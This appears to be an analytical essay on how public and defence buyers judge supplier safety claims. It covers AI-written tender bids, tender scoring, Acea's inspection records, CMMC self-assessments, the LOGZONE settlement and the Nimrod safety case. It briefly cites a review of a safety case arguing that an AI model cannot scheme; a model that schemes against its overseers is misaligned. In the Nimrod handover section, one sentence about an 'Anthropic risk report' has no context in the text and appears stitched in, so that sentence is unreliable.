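On Freelancer.com, buyers used to learn something from whether a proposal fitted the job. A writing tool can now produce a fitting answer from the details in the tender documents, so public buyers who receive AI-written bids should expect to learn less from tailoring. This includes answers to questions meant to get past stock phrases, such as how an AI vendor would protect a particular hospital's patients. Buyers would do better to ask for facts that aren't in the tender documents and that someone other than the vendor can confirm.

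Even before these tools existed, tailoring was probably weaker evidence of a company's safety practice than of a freelancer's coding. A freelancer who writes a proposal will usually do the coding too, so a careful proposal suggests careful coding. In a large company, a bid team may write the answers while engineers in another department do the safety work, so a well-tailored bid shows the bid team's effort but is weak evidence of the engineers' care.

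Safety buyers will also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Most of the coding jobs took hours or days, so an employer who misjudged a proposal soon found out and could read the next one differently. A city might buy an AI system once in several years, and an unsafe system could run for a long time without a visible failure. If employers on Freelancer.com still favored tailored proposals a year after the tool's launch, buyers with so little feedback could keep rewarding empty safety language for much longer.

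It is harder to find an equivalent of past reviews for safety claims, for the same reason. A freelancer's customers can tell whether the website they paid for works. A software vendor's customers can say whether it delivered on time and answered their calls, but most can't tell whether it tested its models properly.

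## Quality scores in public tenders

Unlike an employer on Freelancer.com, who can hire whoever seems best, a public buyer usually has to justify its choice to the bidders who lost. It therefore scores bidders' written answers under rules it publishes in advance. These rules make it harder to favour a friend, but bidders also learn from them what the evaluators hope to read.

### How an answer becomes a score

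The Government Commercial Agency (2022), which runs purchasing agreements for UK public bodies, describes the usual steps in guidance last updated in May 2026. The buyer publishes its criteria and how much each one counts, and defines every score on its scale. For example, a 0 might mean the bidder gave no evidence of the necessary expertise, and a 1 that its evidence was weak or incomplete. Several evaluators score each bid separately against the criteria, not against the other bids. A moderator from outside the team then checks their scores and reasons and helps them agree on a single score.

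Some buyers average the scores instead. According to Cambridge City Council's *How we evaluate tender submissions*, at least three people score the answers and the council takes a moderated average. Graffy, in *Proposal Evaluation Tips & Tricks*, a guide for US governments from a Harvard research group, suggests averaging to give every evaluator an equal voice. Graffy also advises letting the most junior evaluators speak first when the team discusses its scores. In one of the seven US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each bid for an IT contract from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations.

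All this makes scoring fairer and more consistent, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the bidder's work. The Government Commercial Agency tells moderators to watch for comments suggesting that an evaluator considered matters outside the bid, "such as past experience". An evaluator who remembers that a firm skipped safety checks on its last job may therefore have to give full marks to its excellent answer about them. The rule is reasonable because the evaluator may remember wrongly and the firm would have no chance to reply.

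### What two extra marks can be worth

Suppose a council wants a firm to maintain the lifts in its housing blocks. It gives 40 points for price, 20 for a question about safety and 40 for other questions about quality. Under a formula in Graffy's guide, the cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and every other bid gets 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Evaluators mark the safety answer from 0 to 5, so each mark is worth 4 points. Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, bid for the contract:

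| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £900,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Price points (out of 40) | 40 | 36 |
| Other quality points (out of 40) | 30 | 30 |
| Safety points (out of 20) | 12 (3 marks) | 20 (5 marks) |
| Total | 82 | 86 |

Birch wins, although it charges £100,000 more than Alder. It could have charged up to £1,125,000 before Alder matched its score, so its two extra marks for safety were worth £225,000.

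The extra £100,000 may be well spent if Birch's engineers work more safely. But if the two firms follow identical procedures, the council is paying more only for better writing. This could happen if Alder's supervisor described the procedures in a short paragraph, while Birch's bid writer took each phrase from the council's description of a top answer and wrote a few sentences about it.

Bidders have good reason to put this effort into the questions that count most. Cambridge City Council publishes the value of each question and advises suppliers to answer the more valuable ones more fully. But it also makes the winner's statements part of the contract and treats failure to deliver on them as a material breach, which should discourage empty promises if bidders expect the council to check.

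### Which content earns marks

*Developing More Competitive Proposals* (2018), a study in the Journal of Construction Engineering and Management, examined 71 winning and losing proposals from building contractors. It compared their contents with the scores they received from the owners (the clients paying for the work). Plans for managing a project scored higher when they emphasised matters within the contractor's control, the design, and concealed conditions, such as bad ground found only after digging starts. The study also encourages contractors who suggest changes to review the options fully and state how each would affect the cost and schedule.

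Owners seem to have rewarded attention to what could go wrong on the particular job. This is sensible, because a contractor who has studied the site should find it easier to write about hidden problems there. But the study presents its results as advice on winning work, and a contractor could follow that advice by adding a section on concealed conditions without studying the site any more closely.

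This is thin evidence for a buyer who cares about safety. The study measured owners' scores, so it can't show whether contractors with high scores built well or had fewer accidents. It also doesn't separate the effect of keywords from the effect of the thinking behind them. Testing whether tender scores predict safe work is difficult in any case, because the buyer sees only the winner do the job and can't know whether the second-placed bidder would have done better.

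AI writing tools could make the scores even less useful. UK government guidance from March 2024 told public bodies to let suppliers use AI and not to score their answers about whether they had used it. In *AI and procurement*, the procurement lawyer Beriro warns that if bidders all give these tools the same tender documents, their answers could become almost identical. Beriro also expects some suppliers to bid more often, which would leave evaluators with less time for each bid.

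If a writing tool raised Alder's safety answer to 5 marks, Alder would win by 90 points to 86. The council would save £100,000, and if the two firms were equally safe, it would lose nothing. But Alder would win by the same margin even if it were much less safe than Birch. Once every bidder gets full marks for safety, the safety question no longer affects who wins, and a tender meant to reward quality can turn into a competition on price.

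### The hospital cleaners and ChatGPT

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected a losing bidder's challenge to the marks given for AI in ruling no. 8092 of 20 October 2025, according to *AI in tenders*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The winning company had cited ChatGPT-4 in its bid under several criteria. The third-placed company argued that the technology promised performance the winner couldn't guarantee, and that the evaluators had given it too many points.

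The October ruling was probably the appeal in a case about cleaning hospitals in Umbria, which a regional court in Rome had decided in March, because the facts match. *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta* (Genuessi, 2025), a commentary on the March judgment, makes clear that the AI was part of the service offered by the winner, Dussmann, which planned to use it to process data and run the cleaning more efficiently. Bird & Bird, however, describes the winner as having used ChatGPT to prepare its bid.

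The rival, Romeo Gestioni, argued that Dussmann's extremely technical and sometimes cryptic language hid abstract models that nobody had shown to work, and that the buyer had accepted them without investigation. But its lawyers relied largely on their own ChatGPT queries to argue that the plans were impossible. The regional court found this argument far too general. It also held that Romeo was trying to replace the evaluators' judgment with its own, which Italian courts allow only when the evaluators have been plainly illogical or unreasonable or have got the facts wrong.

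The Council of State set a similar standard. According to Bird & Bird, a challenger who calls a bid technically unfeasible must offer "specific and verifiable demonstrations". Opinions and arguments from principle are not enough to overturn a consistent evaluation.

Romeo also argued that some of Dussmann's costs would be €4.5 million, not the stated €1.63 million, partly because the AI would need a sophisticated network of sensors. The buyer had already asked Dussmann twice to justify its low price and had accepted the explanations, and the regional court saw no reason to overrule the buyer. But the buyer's check tested whether Dussmann could afford to deliver the service, and a firm could pass it with AI that didn't work.

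The court's standard is hard for a rival to meet. Dussmann could earn points by describing its system, but Romeo needed proof to have them removed and had no access to the system. Still, if courts accepted weaker evidence, losing bidders could reopen almost any tender by disagreeing with the marks. It makes more sense for the buyer to ask for proof before awarding the points. Bird & Bird recommends that buyers specify measurable results, test whether the technology works and audit it periodically.

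The case also provides a little evidence that evaluators do not simply reward fashionable words such as "AI". On at least one important criterion, the organisational model, they gave higher marks to bidders who had not planned to use AI. However, this evidence comes from one criterion in one tender.

### An Italian utility that scored the work itself

Acea, which supplies electricity and water in the Rome area, found a way to award points for contractors' actions rather than their written claims. It hired contractors to maintain its power grid, choosing them on price alone. After some deadly accidents, it changed how its engineers inspected work sites. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) analysed almost ten years of results in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*.

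The new inspections began on 16 October 2007. Engineers passed or failed each site on a fixed list of 136 safety and quality items, which included helmets, warning signs, materials and machinery. They could check about 34 of these on a typical visit. To limit corruption, Acea randomly chose the sites each week and the three engineers who would inspect them.

At first, Acea didn't tell contractors what the results were for. On 20 December 2007 it announced that they would count in future awards. Each firm would get a record between 0 and 1, based on the items it had passed over the previous 12 months, with more weight on the items Acea considered more important. Acea would then award each contract to the firm with the highest score on this formula:

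score = 0.75 × (1 − price ÷ reserve price) + 0.25 × record

The reserve price is the starting price from which firms offered discounts. Suppose it was €300,000, and one firm had a record of 0.9 while another had 0.5. The first firm's better record earned it 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 more points. To make up for that, the second would have to bid €40,000 less than the first, since 0.75 × 40,000 ÷ 300,000 is also 0.1.

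Before the announcement, contractors complied with about 25% of the items that engineers checked. They complied with more than 80% between the announcement and Acea's first award under the new formula, and with about 90% from then until the data end in 2017. Compliance on site safety rose from 31% before the announcement to 75% between the announcement and that first award, and eventually to 96%.

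The low starting figure shows that some other safeguards had achieved little. Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. Engineers were already visiting sites with the new list during the first two months, but contractors still failed about three-quarters of the items until they learned that the results could lose them future work.

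There was no comparison group of contractors who had the same inspections without the announcement, so the evidence that the announcement caused the improvement comes mainly from timing and from which items improved. Compliance jumped after four of the five meetings at which Acea explained the scheme. Before the first meeting, contractors were more likely to fail the items with the most weight in the formula, but afterwards they were more likely to pass them. A general improvement in response to the inspectors' new tablet computers would not explain that reversal.

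Contractors could also have neglected everything that wasn't on the list. Blackouts provide a partial check, because they didn't count towards a firm's record. They became rarer and shorter in Acea's area compared with those of other utilities. Leaks from Acea's water network, which the scheme didn't cover, did not improve. The higher scores therefore seem to reflect better work on the grid. The evidence on accidents is less direct, because Andreyanov and colleagues calculated the safety benefit, €3.5–5.3 million a year, from the improvement in compliance and the estimated chance of a deadly accident.

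### Who paid for the improvement

Acea seems to have got better work without paying more. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found no significant overall change in contract prices. Prices fell just after the announcement, as firms competed for contracts on which they might be inspected, and rose again once firms had established good records.

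The 2023 version compares Acea with other Italian utilities and finds much the same pattern. After the announcement, winning firms cut their prices by an extra 6–7% of the reserve price, but this effect then disappeared. When Acea began using the formula, winning prices fell again, by 3–5% of the reserve price. The paper estimates, using a model of the bidding, that the switch reduced the average winner's profit by about 12%, or €1,100 per contract. If that is right, contractors bore much of the cost of the improvement.

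The price result depends on adjusting for differences between contracts, such as the type of auction. Without this adjustment, Acea's average winning discount fell from 21.7% to 19.0% after the announcement, while the other utilities' rose from 21.3% to 23.0%, which would suggest that Acea paid more.

Acea used the formula for only about a year. Contractors strongly opposed it, and lawyers disputed whether Italian and EU rules allowed a buyer to score a supplier's record instead of its bid. In 2011 Acea went back to choosing contractors on price, but gave its inspectors the power to suspend work if they found major problems. Compliance stayed at around 90%, so inspections with an immediate consequence may be enough to keep standards high once firms have invested in meeting them.

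Other buyers can take a supplier's record into account by publishing it as a criterion. Graffy's sample criteria include references and past experience with the government, and US federal evaluators also consider how relevant a bidder's past performance is. But a buyer learns less from a reference than Acea did from its inspections, because the bidder usually chooses who gives the reference.

Acea also had advantages that most buyers lack. It awarded hundreds of similar contracts to a few dozen firms, so a good record was worth having, and its engineers could see whether a worker was wearing a helmet. It gave any firm with fewer than seven recent inspections, such as a newcomer, the average record of the other bidders. A city that buys one AI system every few years could not build such records alone.

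### What public bodies ask AI vendors

US cities mostly rely on what AI vendors tell them. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city started what became the GovAI Coalition in November 2023, after vendors hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting, and the coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. Its *FactSheet for AI Systems* includes questions about what a system does, where the buyer should use it and how the vendor trained it.

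Vendors must complete the sheet to join the Coalition, but many treat it as advertising. Kuehnert and colleagues found that most completed sheets contained little about training data or performance. They quote one vendor who wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another vendor wrote of "thoughtful design" that ensures customers can use AI "safely, responsibly, and ethically", words that a vendor with no safety practice could also write.

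Some answers are less informative than they seem. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can't interpret this without knowing what questions the vendor used. Another, asked about performance, reported a 70–90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which could be accurate even if the reports were full of mistakes. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, which a buyer or rival could have tried to reproduce.

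The sheets were better at describing a system's uses and limits, and 16 of the 39 earned full marks for this. Vendors risk less by publishing this information, and officials can use it to rule out products that don't suit them.

Since the Coalition mainly checks for completeness, an agency has to find out for itself whether the answers are true. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that agencies use the sheet to start a conversation. When one vendor said that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, an agency could have asked who does the reviewing and what they look for. They also recommend independent audits and trials, and suggest that governments share their experiences of vendors. If enough agencies did so, they could begin to build a shared version of Acea's records, though customers' impressions would be a poor substitute for random inspections.

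Testing a system before buying it can be difficult. In Johnson and colleagues' study, based on interviews from 2023 and 2024, cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls. Several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to once harms appeared. Vendors also didn't volunteer basic information. In one chatbot purchase, the risk that it would give residents false information was "not part of the conversation".

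Three of the seven cities had set up separate reviews of AI purchases, where trained staff assess the risks and can ask the vendor to change the system. Some cities had also adopted contract terms from the Coalition that require vendors to fix problems and let the city monitor and audit how well the system works. These terms give a city the legal right to check a vendor's answers, but the city still needs staff with the time and skill to do so.

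Federal agencies have more formal procedures. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* explains that they must evaluate bids against the criteria they published and record their reasons well enough to defend the award if a losing bidder protests. These duties concern how an agency reaches its decision, so a well-documented award can still rest on a bidder's false answer. Rules specific to AI have also changed, with the Trump administration revoking a Biden-era memo that set requirements for how federal agencies govern their use of AI.

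Many AI tools never go through a tender. City employees can often buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, accept it as a donation, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. In some cities, the IT department learns about a tool only after a colleague has started using it. The city may not have asked the vendor about safety, and it usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, without the audit rights it might have negotiated in a tender.

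## Self-reported cybersecurity scores of US defence contractors

The US Defense Department has the right to audit its suppliers, which many cities lack, but for years it mostly relied on what suppliers reported about their own cybersecurity. About 200,000 companies supply the department, and many keep sensitive military information on their own computers. The department let those companies score themselves against a fixed list of 110 security requirements and checked a small number of the companies itself.

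### Starting from 110

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the list, which is called NIST SP 800-171. It protects "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but which the government restricts by law or policy. For example, a company must protect data on removable media such as USB sticks and test its plan for responding to incidents. Defence contracts have required companies to follow the list since 2016.

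The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), a proposed rule, describes how a contractor scores itself. The contractor first writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each requirement. It then starts from 110 and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how serious the gap is. A contractor usually loses all the points for a half-finished safeguard, according to slides from DIBCAC (2020), the department's cybersecurity assessment centre.

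Scores range from −203 to 110, so a firm can lose up to 313 points, or nearly 3 per requirement on average. A firm that scores 0 may therefore have met about 70 of the 110 requirements.

Since late 2020, contractors have had to file their scores in a government database before they can win a contract that involves this information. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also requires the date by which they expect to reach 110. The score can be up to three years old. A firm with gaps could file a low score and a plan for closing them.

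A contractor's score is much easier to check than the claims in most safety policies. A score of 110 means that the firm has met every item on a public list, with no discretionary language that could excuse a gap. But firms report their own scores, so a firm can claim 110 without having met every item.

### Checking the plan or the network

DIBCAC's slides describe three kinds of assessment. In a basic assessment, the contractor scores itself. In a medium one, government assessors read its documents and discuss them with staff. In a high one, they also look over employees' shoulders to see whether the safeguards work.

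Only the high assessment tests practice directly. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* describes checks in which DIBCAC planned to read companies' security plans and supporting documents. DIBCAC's director, Nicholas DelRosso, said that the assessors weren't "actually going out and verifying the implementation". They could catch a firm that had reported a score of 110 without writing a proper plan, but would probably miss one that had written an excellent plan but not followed it.

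### What government auditors found

Before the scoring database existed, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) selected 26 of 12,075 contractors and assessed nine of them. It found that contractors did not consistently implement the safeguards their contracts required.

The audit showed that the department couldn't rely on a signed contract as proof of security. The audit couldn't show how common the problem was, because it covered only nine firms, which weren't a statistical sample. It also tested firms' compliance with their contracts, not the accuracy of scores, which firms didn't yet have to file.

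In 2022 the DoD Inspector General again raised concerns about removable media, physical security and incident response plans. The official in charge of contracting policy disagreed with a recommendation for further checks, arguing that extending them to contracts awarded before 30 November 2020 would require new rules and negotiations, at substantial cost. The Inspector General replied that contracting officers already had the authority to order assessments.

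The DoD Inspector General later published a special report on common cybersecurity weaknesses. Contractors can use it to look for gaps before they attest to their security, which may help firms that have made honest mistakes but does little about firms that never check.

### Who gets checked

The way the Department of Defense chooses which firms to assess makes it hard to estimate how many self-reported scores are wrong. The department says its assessors are best suited to checking a "relatively small subset" of suppliers, those that handle sensitive information for high-priority programmes. If assessors also favour firms they suspect of poor security, their results will make contractors in general look worse than they are. But firms on important programmes may have larger security budgets than most, which would make contractors in general look better than they are.

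DIBCAC planned to pick companies with a variety of self-reported scores for the document checks that Inside Defense described. This is better than checking only suspicious firms, but it isn't random selection.

The department could estimate the share of suppliers with inflated scores to within about 5 percentage points by carrying out a high assessment of 400 randomly chosen firms. No such study seems to have been published. Random checks might also encourage honesty, as they seem to have done among the Italian utility Acea's contractors once the results affected future work.

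A survey commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, gives a rough idea of how many firms fail an outside check. It covered 302 contractors. Among those that had been through a third-party assessment, 63% said they had passed at the first attempt, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That would mean 37% had not, even though 97% of the assessed firms had used outside help to prepare. Firms that haven't yet sought an assessment may be less ready. However, CyberSheath benefits if contractors think they need help, and nobody checked the contractors' answers.

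In the same survey, contractors' average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). A firm that reports a score of 51 is admitting that it fails at least 12 requirements, so many contractors evidently don't just claim a perfect score. But only 65% were confident that their score was accurate, down from 89%. Contractors may have become more aware of how strictly an outsider would score them. The survey can't show whether the scores became less accurate.

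### LOGZONE's 110

In one case, a contractor's own score can be compared directly with the government's. LOGZONE, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop (2026). When DIBCAC assessed the company in 2024, it gave LOGZONE a score of −170.

LOGZONE had kept only 33 of the 313 points it could have lost. Even if every requirement it met was worth just one point, it had met less than a third of the requirements.

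In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The government alleged that the company had knowingly submitted false claims for payment on two Navy contracts while failing to implement required safeguards between May 2021 and March 2025. The lack of some of these safeguards could have let someone exploit its systems or steal sensitive defence information. These remain allegations, since the settlement did not determine liability.

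A few disputed items can't explain a gap of 280 points, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied deliberately. LOGZONE might have scored itself carelessly, or its security might have got worse before the government checked it. The case is also a poor guide to the typical contractor, because the Justice Department is more likely to pursue extreme gaps than small ones.

A company can violate the False Claims Act without deliberately lying, because the Act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether a claim is true. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Because the Act covers more than deliberate lies, even honest but overconfident firms have a reason to check their networks before they file a score.

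The threat is weaker if few firms expect to be caught. The Act lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, but no insider exposed LOGZONE. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the case began with the government's own assessment. The settlement came more than eight months into the fiscal year and was the first publicly reported that year over contractors' cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026).

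Suppose a firm could save $250,000 by skipping safeguards and expected to pay what LOGZONE paid if caught. It would gain on average unless its chance of being caught was at least 49%. The real threshold could be much lower, because a firm might also fear losing future contracts. But when assessors visit only a small share of suppliers, even a large penalty may not deter a firm from reporting a false 110.

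### Replacing self-scores with certificates

The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from what it called a "self-attestation" model. The first version had five levels and drew about 750 public comments, many of them about cost. In 2021 the department cut it to three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it |
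|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 more | An outside firm for the 110 and DIBCAC for the 24, every three years |

A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies. At Levels 2 and 3, a contractor can win work with some gaps if it reaches a minimum score, but it must then close them within 180 days. The self-assessment rules began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, and Phase 2, which would have widely required outside assessments, was due a year later.

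The Department of Defense turned to private assessors because it lacked the staff to check every contractor. Contractors choose and pay the firm that assesses them, which gives the firm a reason to please them. To limit this, assessor firms must follow international standards on impartiality, and individual assessors must pass exams. DIBCAC also tests each assessor firm's security, which shows whether the firm can protect its clients' data but not whether it will assess those clients strictly.

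DIBCAC is also responsible for Level 3 and for the department's own assessments under NIST SP 800-171, according to DCMA, the contract management agency that runs it. Approving private assessors leaves it less time for visits like the one that exposed LOGZONE.

### Too few assessors, and who pays them

Contractors objected to the cost. The department estimates that each assessment costs $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. About three-quarters of the department's suppliers are small businesses, and some may stop bidding for defence work. Compliance may cost small businesses more than $7 billion in total, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026).

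The department reasonably answered part of this objection by pointing out that, at Levels 1 and 2, CMMC adds no safeguards that contracts didn't already require. A firm that truthfully reported 110 should therefore face only the cost of proving it, while a firm that has to buy new security equipment to pass is paying for safeguards it had already agreed to provide. But for a small company with good security, the assessment alone could cost more than a defence contract is worth.

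Contractors also feared that they wouldn't find an assessor in time. By December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessor firms and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. About 31,000 companies a year receive contracts that include the department's cybersecurity clause. If only half of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 57 assessments a year. Subcontractors would add to that number.

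GAO found the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials said a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix a shortage, and that frequent use could defeat the purpose of checking contractors.

### The July 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended Phase 2, which would have made outside assessments widely mandatory four months later. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk. The department set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Contractors still had to meet the 110 requirements, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that officials could still demand self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

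Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, objected that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard (Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). The suspension left all 110 requirements in place but removed the deadline that would have forced many contractors to show an outsider that they met them.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is better evidence of the burden on contractors than of the accuracy of their scores, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Cummings (2026) explains in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that universities that do defence research asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's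 experts.

Davies also said that CMMC should rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The criticism is fair, because a network can change many times before a three-year certificate expires. But a Level 2 self-assessment also lasts three years, so going back to self-assessment wouldn't solve the problem. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

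In the meantime, some contractors may have more reason to inflate their scores than they did before CMMC. Under the old rules, a firm could report a low score and still compete for work. Now a firm needs a minimum score to win a contract that calls for a Level 2 self-assessment, and it scores itself. The department says it will continue its own assessments, but it started CMMC because it could not carry out enough of them.

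## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) had to judge one safety document about one type of aircraft, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. This was a simpler job than that of the US Defense Department, which had far more suppliers than it could check. The MOD had its own engineers and an independent adviser, but it still accepted the document, which had faults that anyone could have found by reading it.

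On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, its crew had fire and smoke warnings. They couldn't reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the wider causes on behalf of the government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He retold the story in a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

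### How three organisations made the document

The Nimrod document was a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an outside review of a safety case from Google DeepMind. Britain introduced safety case rules for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and introduced them for military aircraft in September 2002. According to slides by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, safety cases are required partly because developers know more about their products than regulators do (Kelly, 2011). This gap in knowledge also makes the argument hard for a regulator to check.

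BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. The MOD team responsible for the aircraft commissioned and accepted this work, then carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The process ran from 2001 to 2005, according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

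BAE Systems' predecessors had designed the Nimrod and its later modifications, so the company had the design records but was also looking for mistakes in its own past work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that Haddon-Cave called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff located old documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

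In another speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to the safety case.

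BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it only vaguely recommended "further work". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. The duct carried air at about 400 degrees through a bay where fuel could collect, and the Review concluded that the duct ignited the fire on XV230.

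### The handover meetings

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off. The Review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. BAE Systems knew how much it had left out, whereas Anthropic's risk report was wrong because nobody had thought of the contractor platforms.

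Deception was only part of the reason the customer accepted the work. The MOD team had BAE Systems' reports but didn't read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting. According to the Review, it asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings, and it later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

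QinetiQ was advising the buyer, the MOD, so it didn't have an auditor's usual reason to go easy on the firm being checked. But it had never clarified its role. The MOD could be reassured by having an independent adviser even though that adviser had not done the checking.

The MOD team then had a second chance to catch the problem when it had to rate the outstanding risks itself. It must have known by then that some hazards remained open, but it rated H73 "Tolerable", which the Review called plainly wrong. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, later told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe if they had known then what they knew by the time of the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

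Some of that knowledge was available at the time. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call".

### What reading could have revealed

The table sorts the main faults by what someone would have needed in order to find them. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, describes most of these faults in its manual.

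| In the safety case | In reality | What would have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of hazards open and 30% unclassified | The analysis was unfinished | The reports themselves |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 | Maintenance records |
| No recognition that fuel from a nearby valve could enter the bay | Fuel had escaped from this valve during refuelling and could re-enter the fuselage | Incident records |
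| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight | A conversation with the crew |
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Design drawings or a look at the aircraft |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | A look at the aircraft |

The open and unclassified hazards were reason enough to refuse to sign, and a clerk with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted them. Finding the other faults required outside information, though much of it was easy to get. A single visit to RAF Kinloss might have shown that the claims about the duct, its insulation and the fire suppression were wrong.

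One outside figure, the fleet's 30 leaks a year, is useful for checking the leak estimate. If the estimate of one leak per million flying hours covered all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would mean that the fleet flew 30 million hours a year, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. If the estimate applied to each coupling separately, the mismatch would be smaller, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic.

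Some of the errors were specific enough to sound well informed. An engineer who read the false claim that the bay had fire suppression would have worried less about a fire there, and the Military Aviation Authority thinks this reassurance could have discouraged further questions. Such a claim can be more persuasive to an expert, who understands how much protection a working system would give.

The Review also lists faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long, obscure and repetitive, partly to give them what Haddon-Cave calls a "thud factor" and to justify the invoice. They often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. These faults are good reasons to demand better safety cases, but they would not have helped a reader identify the Nimrod as unusually dangerous if the safety cases for safer aircraft had them too.

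The Nimrod episode is weak evidence about how well experts can judge a safety case by reading it, because the experts involved barely read the document. It is stronger evidence that a buyer can employ experts, hire others as advisers and still get no expert scrutiny. To avoid this, a buyer could ask the adviser which pages raised doubts and what evidence settled them. An adviser who had not opened the reports would struggle to answer.

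### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave mainly blamed the assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This made writing the safety case seem like just paperwork. The MOD also "outsourced its thinking", in his phrase, by assuming it could relax once it had given the job to the aircraft's manufacturer.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it seemed. British Aerospace didn't fit the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling until about 1989, and the RAF began using the ageing fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of the record therefore predated the conditions that led to the fire. The fleet had also lost at least three aircraft, one of them after a fire that the crew couldn't suppress. Those accidents had different causes, but they should have made people less willing to take safety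 for granted.

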